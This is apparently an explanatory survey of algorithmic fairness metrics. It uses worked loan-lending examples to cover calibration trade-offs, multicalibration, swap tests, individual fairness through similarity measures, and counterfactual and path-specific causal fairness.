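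The pooled score is globally calibrated, and its imbalance is zero. At a score of 0.727, the repayment rates are 0.80 and 0.64, a difference of 0.16. The weight is 0.55 × 60/110 × 50/110 = 0.1364, so the weighted difference is 0.0218. At a score of 0.222, the difference is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14 and the weight is 0.45 × 40/90 × 50/90 = 0.1111, so the weighted difference is 0.0156. The two weighted differences add up to 0.0374.

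On the other side of the equation, the mean squared error is 0.1869. Group A makes up 60 percent of repayers and 40 percent of defaulters, a difference of 0.2. The product is 0.1869 × 0.2 = 0.0374, so the two sides are equal.

| | Pooled score | Group-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted imbalance | 0 | 0.0362 |
| Weighted miscalibration | 0.0374 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 0.1869 | 0.1812 |
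| Mean squared error × 0.2 | 0.0374 | 0.0362 |

Switching to the group-specific score turns all the miscalibration into imbalance. The total falls slightly because the group-specific score is more accurate.

In the derivation, weighted miscalibration for a globally calibrated score equals Cov(Y, G) − Cov(S, G), the part of the association between group and repayment that the score does not capture. Weighted imbalance equals Cov(S, G) minus the part of that covariance explained by differences in repayment. Adding the two cancels Cov(S, G), so their sum depends only on how well the score separates repayers from defaulters and how unevenly the groups are divided between those two outcomes.

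The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows. If all the violations are zero, the product is zero, so either the score makes no errors or the base rates are equal. Elzayn and Goldin call the product a "total unfairness budget". A change that leaves accuracy the same can only move unfairness from one form to another, while reducing accuracy increases the total.

The experiments tested the identity on four standard datasets: COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing. Four types of model were trained with increasing numbers of features, and their scores were adjusted to be globally calibrated, then sorted into 20 bins of equal size. The measured totals closely followed the formula in every dataset. Since the identity is a mathematical fact, this agreement mainly shows that binning and limited data do not distort the totals much. With more features, the total generally fell, but its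 split between imbalance and miscalibration changed.

In experiments, existing methods for making models fairer that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase another, and they often increased the total by reducing accuracy. On the COMPAS dataset, a penalty on imbalance among people with a positive label increased imbalance among people with a negative label so much that it changed direction. In some of the other datasets, both imbalances decreased.

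The terms of the identity can be positive or negative, so violations in opposite directions offset each other. Suppose two groups both have a base rate of 50 percent. The bank knows group A well and gives half its members a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. It knows nothing about group B and gives everyone 0.5. Both sets of scores are calibrated. Repayers average 0.82 in group A and 0.50 in group B, while defaulters average 0.18 and 0.50. The imbalances of +0.32 and −0.32 sum to zero, but with a threshold of 0.6 the bank would refuse everyone in group B.

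Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness go together in yes-or-no predictions, but the identity supports this only for the net total, in which violations can offset each other. They acknowledge that such offsetting may not be ethically acceptable, and that a regulator concerned about the largest violation would have to limit it separately.

The conflict can also disappear when the outcome is a number. Suppose the label is the share of a loan that someone repays, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the bank knows only whether each person will repay more than half. It predicts 0.75 for those who will and 0.25 for the rest. Group A makes up 90 percent of the upper half and 10 percent of the lower half, but within each half, repayment does not depend on group. The predictions are calibrated and balanced in both groups, although they are imperfect and the groups repay very different amounts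 on average.

### Calibrated scores that reject good borrowers

Algorithmic redlining can pass a calibration test. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that if Black and white applicants from the same area default equally often, scores based only on the area are calibrated for both groups.

We can construct a small example of this using the base rates from the loan example. Suppose the bank scores people only by whether they live in the north or the south of a city.

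| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| North, score 0.80 | 60 applicants, 48 repay | 20 applicants, 16 repay |
| South, score 0.30 | 40 applicants, 12 repay | 80 applicants, 24 repay |

In both groups, 80 percent of people with a score of 0.80 repay, and 30 percent of people with a score of 0.30 do. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves 60 people from group A, as before, but only 20 from group B.

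Suppose the bank also has everyone's payslips. Among the 80 southern applicants from group B, 20 have steady jobs, and 16 of those 20 would repay. That is the same repayment rate as in the north, so the bank could lend to them on its usual terms. If it ignores the payslips, it refuses half of the 32 group B repayers it could have identified. The payslips might also help some southern applicants from group A, but only 40 percent of that group live in the south.

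Metrics that compare decisions with labels do show a difference here. The true positive rate is 80 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B. But an honest bank that had no payslips would produce the same numbers. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) points out that nobody can detect this kind of manipulation from scores and outcomes alone. An investigator would also need to know what other information the bank had.

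Ignoring information can even make another fairness metric look better. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending for defendants in the COMPAS data and applied a rule that detained anyone above 25 percent. Black defendants had a higher false positive rate than white defendants. They then merged growing numbers of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave each of them the group's average risk. The false positive rates became equal once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, which is barely better than random. The Black defendants detained at that point were no longer the riskiest ones.

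### Bins

Few people share the same score when scores have many decimal places. Analysts therefore sort similar scores into bins and compare the groups' outcomes within each bin. The result can depend on how wide the bins are.

The group-specific score is perfectly calibrated, but it appears miscalibrated when scores are split into one bin above 0.5 and one below. In the upper bin, 80 percent of group A and 64 percent of group B repay, because the two groups have different scores within the bin. With narrow bins, no bin contains both groups, so their repayment rates can't be compared within a bin.

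Wide bins can also hide errors. Suppose a bank gives a score of 0.9 to people with a 70 percent chance of repaying, and 0.7 to an equal number with a 90 percent chance. In a bin that covers both scores, the average score is 0.8 and 80 percent of people repay, so the scores appear correct. Narrower bins would reveal the mistake, but each would contain fewer people and give a less reliable repayment rate.

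Many risk tools report only broad categories, such as low, medium and high. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a court could make such categories calibrated by using different cutoffs for different groups. The same level of risk would then count as high in one group and medium in another, so the court would detain some people and release others who were equally risky. If the court instead held everyone to the same cutoffs, the categories would usually fail the calibration test.

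### Hidden subgroups

The bank's neighbourhood score is calibrated for group B as a whole but badly wrong for southern applicants with steady jobs, who score 0.30 but have an 80 percent chance of repaying. To protect people in this position, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed *multicalibration*, which requires a score to be approximately calibrated for every subgroup in a large collection. The collection might include every subgroup an analyst can define by combining four features or with a small decision tree. Subgroups can overlap and need not involve a protected attribute.

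An algorithm produces such a score by finding a subgroup whose members' outcomes differ from their scores and correcting those scores, repeating until it finds no large errors. In the loan example, it would raise the scores of the 20 southern applicants with steady jobs from 0.30 to about 0.80 and lower those of the other 60 southern applicants from group B to about 0.13. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that an existing score can be made multicalibrated without increasing its mean squared error, which makes multicalibration easier to adopt than metrics that require a lender to give up accuracy.

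However, the search can be computationally difficult, as with subgroup fairness. The formal definition also allows errors for a small fraction of each subgroup, because some scores apply to too few people to be checked.

Ordinary training sometimes makes these corrections unnecessary. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports that an uncorrected model had low multicalibration error on one dataset, but on the others it had higher error than the corrected models.

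*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating a given score's multicalibration error can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated score from scratch. It also cites a recent result that the number of people needed to learn such a score grows roughly with the cube of the desired precision, so halving the permitted error requires about eight times as many people.

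Multicalibration covers only subgroups identifiable from the recorded features. If the bank never asked for payslips, its neighbourhood score could be multicalibrated and still lead it to reject the same 16 borrowers.

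## What do comparisons between similar individuals add?

Suppose two lenders each receive 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. At each lender, 60 applicants from group A and 50 from group B have high savings. The *uniform lender* approves everyone with high savings. The *reversing lender* approves applicants with high savings from group A but applicants with low savings from group B.

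| | Uniform lender | Reversing lender |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, high savings (60) | Approves all, 48 repay | Approves all, 48 repay |
| Group A, low savings (40) | Refuses all, 12 would have repaid | Refuses all, 12 would have repaid |
| Group B, high savings (50) | Approves all, 32 repay | Refuses all, 8 would have repaid |
| Group B, low savings (50) | Refuses all, 8 would have repaid | Approves all, 32 repay |

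Both lenders produce the eight counts in the constructed example. If each also gives a score of 0.727 to the people it approves and 0.222 to the people it refuses, every oblivious metric has the same value for both lenders, although someone from group B with high savings would get a loan from only one of them.

### The swap test

The *swap test* changes a person's protected attribute, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the decision changes. A classifier passes if no decision changes, and the share of decisions that change measures how badly it fails. At the uniform lender the share is zero, because the decision depends only on savings. At the reversing lender, all 200 decisions change. If people from group A were switched to group B, high savers would lose their loans and low savers would get them. The reverse would happen to people switched from group B to group A.

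In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) turned this idea into a method for testing software. The tester compares two outputs of the same program, so the test doesn't require real applicants or knowledge of who would repay. Their tool, Themis, generates applicants from a list of the valid values for each input and runs the software on them. They tried it on 20 pieces of software, 12 of which came from earlier research on avoiding discrimination. The techniques for removing discrimination often failed, and in the worst case the software discriminated against 98 percent of a subset of the possible inputs.

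The swap test can give different results for invented applicants than for real ones. Suppose a bank sorts people into 100 combinations of income and savings, and a person's group affects the decision in only five of them. If every combination counts equally, swapping the group changes 5 percent of decisions. But if 30 percent of the bank's customers fall into those five combinations, swapping the group changes 30 percent of decisions about customers.

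Outsiders can sometimes run a swap test on a live system by posing as users. Procaccia and de Raaij describe a 2015 experiment by Datta, Tschantz and Datta, who created Google profiles, half set to male and half to female. The researchers used each profile to visit job-search websites and then a newspaper's homepage, where they recorded the adverts. An advert for executive jobs paying more than $200,000 appeared 1,816 times for the male profiles and 311 times for the female ones. The gender setting affected the adverts, but the counts don't show whether Google or the advertiser was responsible.

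A language model that screens job applications is harder to test, because a CV usually has no field for race or sex. An auditor has to change details that suggest them, for example by submitting the same CV under different names. A name can also suggest age, religion or social class, so the auditor needs many names for each group before attributing a difference to race. The model may also answer differently when it receives the same CV twice, so a single changed answer could be chance. The auditor then has to submit each version repeatedly and compare how often each answer appears.

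### Ignoring the protected attribute

*Fairness through unawareness* means withholding the protected attribute G from the classifier. Such a classifier always passes the swap test. Its decision is a function f(X) of the other features, so changing G while holding X fixed cannot change it, whatever X contains.

The bank that scored people only by neighbourhood would pass the swap test, although it approved three times as many people from group A as from group B. It would pass even if neighbourhood and group membership matched exactly.

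Galhotra and colleagues cite a case from 2016, when Amazon used software to decide where in the United States to offer free same-day delivery. The software did not explicitly consider race, but it left out minority neighbourhoods, often while including every surrounding neighbourhood. Amazon reversed the decision after politicians and residents protested.

Dwork and colleagues call such stand-ins *redundant encodings* and warn that they can be hard to recognise. They cite a study of Facebook users that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the preferences his male friends stated, so deleting his own answer from his profile would not have hidden it.

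Failing the swap test is more informative because it shows that the protected attribute directly affects the decision. That effect isn't always unfair. Wisconsin uses separate risk assessment tools for men and women because a shared tool can overestimate women's risk, yet these separate tools could fail the test.

Even the reversing lender's policy can be defended, because among its applicants from group B, 64 percent of low savers would repay but only 16 percent of high savers would. Perhaps the most successful people in group B put their money into family businesses instead of savings accounts. If the lender ignored group membership and approved all the high savers, 42 of its 50 borrowers from group B would default. It would make the same mistake as the employer who overlooked one group's talented engineering students. Treating people fairly can therefore require knowing their group. In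 the title of Dwork and colleagues' paper, *Fairness Through Awareness*, "awareness" refers to a measure of how similar people are, which can take group membership into account.

### Similar chances for similar people

Dwork and colleagues proposed a condition that lets an analyst specify which differences between people matter. It requires a similarity measure d(x, y), the distance between persons x and y for the purpose of the decision. The distance is 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way, and in the simplest version it is at most 1. If M(x) is the probability that the classifier approves person x, the *Lipschitz condition* is:

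|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) describes two college applicants from the same school who have similar grades and test scores, but one has a less wealthy family. If wealth is irrelevant to admission, the distance between them might be 0.01. A classifier that gives them admission chances of 0.9 and 0.7 violates the condition, because the difference of 0.2 is greater than 0.01.

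The swap test is a special case in which two people who differ only in their protected attribute are at distance 0, and all other pairs are at distance 1.

An ordinary threshold usually violates the Lipschitz condition. A bank that uses one approves one person for a loan and refuses another whose score is slightly lower, which the condition allows only if the distance between them is 1. Dwork and colleagues therefore let classifiers decide partly at random. Suppose five applicants have savings of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 thousand dollars, and the distance between two people is the difference in their savings divided by 100 thousand. If the bank always approves the richest and never the poorest, the other three must have approval chances of exactly 25, 50 and 75 percent. Many applicants would find such a lottery strange. Fleisher mentions a similar complaint about law, where strictly treating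 like cases alike would rule out a minimum driving age.

Many classifiers satisfy the condition, including one that gives everyone the same chance. The bank can find the one that costs it least with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution within a set of limits. Each pair of applicants adds one limit, so 200 applicants produce 19,900 limits.

The result for the two lenders depends on the similarity measure:

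| Who counts as alike (distance 0, otherwise 1) | Uniform lender | Reversing lender |
|---|---|---|
| People with the same level of savings | Passes | Fails |
| People who are all more likely to repay than default, or all less likely | Passes | Passes |

The reversing lender fails if similarity is measured by savings, because it approves high savers from group A and refuses those from group B. But it passes if similarity is measured by repayment, because it approves everyone who belongs to a set of people with a repayment rate above 50 percent.

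A similarity measure can also include information that the classifier lacks. The neighbourhood bank passed a calibration test while refusing 20 southern applicants from group B who had steady jobs. A measure that used payslips could place those 20 people very close to the northern applicants, whom the bank approved, and the Lipschitz condition would then fail. But that failure, like the error rates, would not show whether the bank had ignored the payslips or never had them.

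### When does similar treatment produce equal rates?

The Lipschitz condition also limits the gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose we pair each person in group A with a different person in an equally large group B. The approval chances within a pair differ by at most the distance between the two people, so the groups' approval rates differ by at most the average distance across pairs.

The pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit. This smallest average is the *Earthmover distance*, which is the Wasserstein-1 distance described earlier with distances between people in place of gaps between scores. Dwork and colleagues proved that when no two people are more than 1 apart, some classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition has a parity gap equal to the Earthmover distance, so no stronger guarantee is possible without further assumptions.

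In the savings example, we can pair 50 high savers from group A with 50 from group B at distance 0, and do the same with 40 low savers from each group. That leaves ten high savers from group A and ten low savers from group B, who pair at distance 1. The average distance over the 100 pairs is 10/100, or 0.10, which equals the uniform lender's parity gap. If 90 people in group A and 10 in group B had high savings, the same rule would allow a gap of 0.80. Treating similar people similarly therefore leads to approximate parity only if the two groups are similar by the chosen measure.

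Dwork and colleagues show how an advertiser could exploit the Lipschitz condition. In a population of 1,000 with a minority of 100, suppose 90 of the minority and 90 of the majority have poor credit. The advertiser first shows these 180 people a less attractive loan offer than everyone else, which seems reasonable. It then replaces that offer with a hostile message designed to drive them away. The condition permits this if the measure places people with good and poor credit far apart. The message reaches 90 percent of the minority but only 10 percent of the majority.

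For such cases, Dwork and colleagues suggest requiring statistical parity and relaxing the Lipschitz condition between groups, while keeping it within each group. Their method matches minority members to majority members so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, then gives the minority members the same treatment as their matches. This makes it harder for a lender to reach parity by deliberately choosing the wrong people.

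### Comparing people with their neighbours

*Consistency* is a simpler metric that compares each person's decision with the average decision for the k people most like them:

consistency = 1 − (1/n) × Σᵢ |Dᵢ − (1/k) × Σⱼ Dⱼ|

Here n is the number of people, Dᵢ is 1 if person i gets a positive decision and 0 otherwise, and j runs over person i's k nearest neighbours. A value of 1 means that everyone gets the same decision as all their neighbours.

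Hort and colleagues print a different formula, which adds up the neighbours' decisions without averaging them and divides the final total by k. If a bank approves everyone and k is 5, each term is |1 − 5| = 4, and consistency comes out as 1 − 4/5 = 0.2 instead of 1. A comment in the source code of AIF360, the IBM toolkit described earlier, contains the same incorrect formula, but the code itself averages the neighbours' decisions. The documentation for another version of the function in AIF360 gives the correct formula.

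The toolkit's code also normally counts people among their own five nearest neighbours. Even someone whose four other neighbours all received the opposite decision then differs from the average by only 0.8, so the values are higher than the definition suggests.

If everyone with the same level of savings counts as a neighbour, consistency is 1 for the uniform lender and about 0.51 for the reversing lender. But if the analyst includes group membership as a feature and weights it so heavily that all of a person's neighbours come from their own group, the reversing lender also scores 1.

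Averaging can hide individual cases, a concern that *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) attributes to earlier work on consistency. When the metric is applied to scores, a value of 0.99 can mean that everyone's score differs slightly from those of similar people, or that one person in 100 has a score completely different from theirs.

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, instead report the gap between each person's prediction and a weighted average of the predictions for people nearby. They prove that if all nearby pairs satisfy the Lipschitz condition, every gap is small, but small gaps don't guarantee that the condition holds. For example, someone with a prediction of 0.5 and two equally close neighbours with predictions of 0.1 and 0.9 has a gap of zero, because the differences cancel out. Anyone with no neighbours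 also has a gap of zero, so Zhao and Ng also report how many people have at least one neighbour.

*Situation testing* takes its name from a legal method for proving discrimination. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) describes how it works on a dataset. For each person who complains, the analyst finds the k most similar people in that person's own group and the k most similar in the other group, then compares the decisions the two sets of people received. If k were 10 and someone from group B with high savings complained about the reversing lender, the analyst would find that the lender refused all ten similar people from group B and approved all ten from group A.

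Comparing several people on each side helps rule out chance, which courts often require. Situation testing also needs only a record of past decisions, whereas the swap test requires running the classifier again. However, situation testing compares a woman who earns $35,000 with men who earn about the same. If employers pay women less for the same work, the comparison does not correct for that gap. The swap test has the same limitation. Counterfactual fairness addresses it by also changing whatever the protected attribute causes.

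### Who decides which people are similar?

Dwork and colleagues consider the similarity measure one of the most difficult parts of their proposal. They want it to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator would usually impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They point out that some institutions already use measures of this kind, such as credit scores and a research system that finds heart patients with similar conditions. Fleisher doubts that such a medical system would include the moral judgements needed to decide who deserves similar treatment.

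Researchers have also tried to learn a measure of similarity from people's judgements. Some ask people which decisions seem unfair, or whether one person deserves better treatment than another. Others ask for exact distances between individuals, which are hard for people to estimate.

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use only questions of the form "is person i more similar to person j or to person k?" They assume that people make more mistakes when j and k are at similar distances from i. If the squared distance from i is 1 for j and 3 for k, the probability of the correct answer, j, is e³/(e¹ + e³), or 88 percent. If the squared distances are 1 and 1.2, it is 55 percent.

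The distance is d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀK(x − y)), where x and y list two people's features and K is a table of weights for the features and their combinations. The method first makes a rough estimate of K from the answers, then adjusts it in small steps to make those answers more likely. Olson and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the estimate approaches the true K as the number of people grows.

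They tested the method on two synthetic datasets and three real ones, covering employment, credit card default and diabetes. For each dataset, they generated a random "true" measure, simulated people's answers, learned a measure from them and trained a classifier to be fair according to it. They then replaced each person with a similar one for whom the classifier was likely to do worse, and calculated the ratio of its new error to its original error. The ratios ranged from 0.996 to 1.007, where 1 means no increase, and those for the learned and true measures differed by only 0.14 to 0.60 percent.

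The agreement is encouraging, but a classifier that gave everyone nearly the same prediction would also have a ratio close to 1 under any measure. No human judges took part. Each synthetic dataset had 120 people and used answers for half of all possible triplets, or about 840,000 answers. At ten seconds per answer, human judges would need more than 2,300 hours.

Human judges could also introduce their own prejudices. Fleisher points out that asking more people reduces random mistakes but not a bias they share. Suppose a thousand judges overstate the distance between people from different groups by 0.2 on average. The learned measure will contain the same error, and the Lipschitz condition will let a bank give otherwise identical applicants from groups A and B approval chances 20 percentage points apart. Fleisher recommends checking the results with group metrics, which may reveal a bias that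 is visible only across many decisions.

Procaccia and de Raaij describe *envy-freeness*, an alternative that requires no similarity measure. Under it, nobody would prefer another person's chances to their own. It suits online adverts because people want to see different ones. But almost every loan applicant wants a loan, so a bank could satisfy envy-freeness only by giving everyone the same chance of getting one.

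### Is similar treatment enough?

Fleisher argues that similar treatment cannot define fairness, because everyone can be treated equally badly. A college that rejects every applicant satisfies the Lipschitz condition. A risk assessment tool that satisfies the condition will still satisfy it if its developers raise everyone's score by the same amount for no reason. A bank could also reverse its approval chances, so that a person with a 90 percent chance now has 10 percent, without changing the size of the difference between any two people.

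Dwork and colleagues' full method partly answers this objection, because it chooses the classifier that best serves the lender among those that satisfy the condition. A profitable bank would have no reason to refuse everyone. But the method does not protect defendants if a court loses little by detaining too many people.

Fleisher also objects that nobody can build the similarity measure without first deciding what is fair. He compares two universities that use race in admissions. One prefers white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. The other treats a Black applicant with a test score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400, to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each university could define a similarity measure under which its decisions satisfy the Lipschitz condition, and the condition gives no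 reason to prefer one measure to the other.

Fleisher accepts that a measure could still be useful for applying moral judgements that people have already made. For example, a bank could use it to check thousands of decisions against principles its regulator had agreed on. But Fleisher argues that for some decisions no accurate measure exists, because the values involved can't be traded off on a single scale.

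In Fleisher's example, an admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. They have the same grades and test scores. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, but the committee is still undecided. If being undecided means that the two are equally far from an ideal applicant, Claire must be as far away as Bridget both before and after the retake. But a better score should bring Claire closer to the ideal, so no set of distances is consistent with the committee's judgments.

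This argument assumes that indecision means exact equality. The committee might be unable to judge differences as small as 20 points, in which case an approximate measure could still identify large inconsistencies. The example is a stronger objection to the idea that every decision has one correct measure.

### Do individual and group fairness conflict?

Suppose an employer finds that its classifier favours men and adjusts it to select more women for interviews. A man who isn't selected points out that women with very similar qualifications were. Researchers often describe this as a conflict between *group fairness*, which compares rates across groups, and *individual fairness*, which requires similar treatment for similar people.

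*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) argues that the two don't conflict in principle. To call the man and the women similar, someone must first decide which differences to ignore, including any obstacles the women faced. That decision involves the same concerns about disadvantage that lead people to use group metrics.

Binns gives the example of a college that believes one group's test scores are 100 points lower because of obstacles outside the applicants' control. The college could require equal admission rates, or it could use a similarity measure that treats a score of 1500 in that group as equivalent to 1600 in the other. Both policies rest on the same belief about the cause of the gap. If the college instead believed that the gap resulted from applicants' free choices, it would have no reason to adopt either.

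The result about the Earthmover distance shows when these two policies agree. If the two groups' scores have the same distribution except for a shift of 100 points, and only scores matter, the adjustment reduces the Earthmover distance to zero. Every classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition then admits both groups at the same rate. If the gap is 150 points and the college attributes only 100 points of it to disadvantage, the adjusted measure still allows unequal rates, but the college would then consider some difference in rates justified.

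Binns also rejects the idea that individual fairness treats people as individuals in a deeper sense. A classifier that satisfies it still judges applicants by what happened to earlier people with the same features. A judge who considers each case on its own merits might weigh circumstances that no feature records.

Binns's argument works best for an organisation that has settled on an explanation for the gap between groups. People who disagree about the explanation will also disagree about which applicants are similar, and they cannot resolve this from the test scores alone, just as nobody could tell from the bank's labels why fewer people in group B had repaid.

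## What does a causal model add?

Every oblivious metric gives the same results for the profiling lender and the wealth lender described earlier, but the two cases differ in what causes what. At the profiling lender, group affects repayment directly, and the lender adds group to financial activity to get its score. At the wealth lender, group affects repayment only through wealth, which the lender uses as its score.

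Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that a given score implies the same probability of repayment at both lenders. The *log-odds* of repayment (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of repaying to the probability of defaulting) are always twice the score. At the profiling lender, group g (+1 or −1) adds 2g to the log-odds and financial activity x adds 2x, so the score is g + x. At the wealth lender, wealth w adds 2w, so the score is w.

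With a threshold of 0, both lenders approve 92 percent of the first group and 8 percent of the second. Both approve 98 percent of the first group's repayers and 50 percent of the second's.

At both lenders, the correction that achieves equalized odds is to subtract g from the score. At the profiling lender, this removes group from the score and leaves only financial activity. At the wealth lender, it adds group to the score, so two equally wealthy people from different groups get scores 2 points apart. A regulator who ordered this correction without knowing the causes would end profiling at one lender but make the other treat equally wealthy people differently.

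*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses these two cases to argue against looking for a single correct statistical criterion. It proposes that researchers state their assumptions about how the data arose and define fairness in terms of them.

### Structural equations and counterfactuals

*Structural equations* add detail to a causal graph by stating how to calculate each variable from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. As Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, the assumptions in a graph lie in its missing arrows. Omitting an arrow from group to savings assumes that group has no direct effect on savings, whereas including it allows for an effect that may be zero.

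Consider the uniform lender, which approves everyone with high savings. Suppose groups A and B are two religious communities, "high" means at least 40 thousand dollars, and these equations hold (in thousands of dollars):

savings = 20 + 10 × (1 if in group A, 0 if in group B) + U

decision = approve if savings ≥ 40

Here U stands for everything else that affects savings, such as help from family.

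An *intervention* replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Researchers write it as do(G = A) to distinguish it from observing that someone belongs to A. For example, customers of private banks may repay more often than other people, but opening a private bank account for everyone would not make them all repay.

A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened to a particular person if something had been different. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes the calculation in three steps. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant from group B who has savings of 32.

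- *Abduction* infers the background factors from what happened. Since 32 = 20 + 0 + U, U is 12.
- *Action* changes the applicant's group to A.
- *Prediction* recalculates everything else. Savings become 20 + 10 + 12 = 42, and the lender approves.

*Counterfactual fairness* requires the prediction to have the same distribution in the real and the counterfactual case. For a decision D, a person with features x in group g, and any other group g′, the condition is:

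P(D(G←g) = d | X = x, G = g) = P(D(G←g′) = d | X = x, G = g)

D(G←g′) is the decision a person would get if their group were changed to g′ and everything the group affects changed accordingly. The uniform lender violates this condition for the applicant with savings of 32. It still passes the swap test, which changes the applicant's group but keeps their savings at 32.

A predictor can also be counterfactually fair and fail the swap test. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars and have more accidents. People of one race prefer red cars more than others do but drive no more aggressively. An insurer that charges more for red cars and ignores race will overcharge people of that race. If the insurer includes race in a linear model, the model can subtract the part of the preference for red that comes from race, leaving only the part that reflects aggression.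 The premium is then counterfactually fair, but it fails the swap test because two owners of identical red cars pay different premiums if they differ in race.

Kusner and colleagues proved that a classifier is counterfactually fair if it uses only *non-descendants* of the protected attribute, meaning variables that the attribute does not affect directly or indirectly. A change of group cannot alter these variables, so it cannot alter the prediction. Papers sometimes describe counterfactual fairness as this rule, but a classifier can break the rule and still be counterfactually fair. The insurer uses car colour, which race affects, and is counterfactually fair because the effects of race cancel out. Such exact cancellation is unusual unless someone designs the predictor to produce it.

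Even a perfect classifier can violate counterfactual fairness. Suppose some employers refuse to hire qualified people from group B, and those people then default because they have no income. A bank that predicted every default correctly would refuse them, but it would have approved them if they had belonged to group A. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, but Kusner and colleagues reject this one because it carries the employers' prejudice into the loan decision.

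Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, takes seriously an objection to counterfactual fairness. If customers are prejudiced against a business owner, the business is more likely to fail, and a loan that ignores this risk may leave the owner in debt. Silva, who co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, answers that public funds or tax incentives for banks could spread the cost of failure. This would protect the borrower, but it depends on governments. If a bank adopts the metric without such support, a borrower whose business fails is still left with the debt.

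### How many decisions would change?

The equation for savings was invented, and a real analyst would know only that 60 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B have high savings. How many of the 100 applicants from group B would the uniform lender have treated differently if they had belonged to group A?

Suppose group membership affects savings, and nothing affects both. Then 60 of the 100 would have had high savings if they had been members of A. The data don't show which 60. Those 60 might include all 50 people who have high savings now, or as few as 10 of them.

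| Applicants from group B | Largest overlap | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Approved either way | 50 | 10 |
| Refused now, approved as members of A | 10 | 50 |
| Approved now, refused as members of A | 0 | 40 |
| Refused either way | 40 | 0 |
| Decisions that change | 10 | 90 |

If being in A never lowers anyone's savings, the overlap is as large as possible, so exactly 10 decisions change. Without that assumption, anywhere from 10 to 90 could change. If each person's savings as a member of one group were independent of their savings as a member of the other, about 50 would change. The net gain is 10 loans in every case. In general, for approval rates a and b, the share of decisions that change lies between |a − b| and the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b.

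More information about applicants can narrow the range. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) uses observed characteristics for this purpose. Suppose half of each group is older and half younger, and age accounts for much of the variation in savings:

| | High savers in A | High savers in B | Changed decisions in B |
|---|---|---|---|
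| Older (50 in each group) | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Younger (50 in each group) | 10 | 5 | 5 to 15 |
| All | 60 | 50 | 10 to 20 |

Every older applicant in group A has high savings, so the 5 older applicants in B without high savings would all have gained. The result is uncertain only for the younger applicants, which narrows the range from 10–90 to 10–20.

All these figures assume that group membership affects savings. Suppose it doesn't, and the link comes from a common cause. People who grow up in a prosperous town are more likely to join community A and also more likely to have high savings:

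| | Share of group A | Share of group B | High savers, either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperous town | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Poor town | 40% | 60% | 30% |

These figures again give 60 percent high savers in A (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30) and 50 percent in B (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30). But this model has no arrow from group to savings, so changing someone's group does not change their savings. No decisions change, so the lender is counterfactually fair.

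### Acceptable and unacceptable routes

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of group membership as unfair, but many people would accept some of these effects. Suppose members of B save $10,000 less because employers underpay them by $6,000 and they give $4,000 more to charity. A lender might accept the difference due to donations but not want to reproduce the employers' discrimination.

A *path-specific effect* is the effect of changing the protected attribute along some routes through the graph while keeping its original value along the others. For the applicant with savings of 32, changing it only along the wage route raises savings to 38, and the lender still refuses. Changing it along every route raises savings to 42, and the lender approves. The refusal therefore violates ordinary counterfactual fairness but satisfies a version that allows effects through the donation route.

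Kilbertus and colleagues define two related criteria, one of which is *unresolved discrimination*. A variable is *resolving* if the protected attribute influences it in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a chain of arrows leads from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If donations are resolving and wages aren't, the uniform lender shows unresolved discrimination through wages. If wealth is resolving, the wealth lender passes and the profiling lender fails, so this criterion distinguishes the two cases, which no oblivious metric could do. The criterion depends only on whether such a chain exists, so an analyst can apply it to the graph without knowing the size of any effect.

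*Proxy discrimination* starts from the opposite presumption. It allows every route from the protected attribute to the decision except those that pass through a *proxy*, a variable such as name or neighbourhood that stands in for the attribute. A score S shows no proxy discrimination based on P if intervening on P would leave its distribution unchanged:

P(S | do(P = p)) = P(S | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′

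Suppose high rents in the south of a city reduce residents' savings by $8,000. A bank that scores people by savings then discriminates by neighbourhood in the causal sense, even if it never sees an address. It can correct this by adding $8,000 to the savings figure it uses for southern residents, but to do so it must know where they live. Withholding a proxy such as neighbourhood is enough only when the proxy affects none of the other features.

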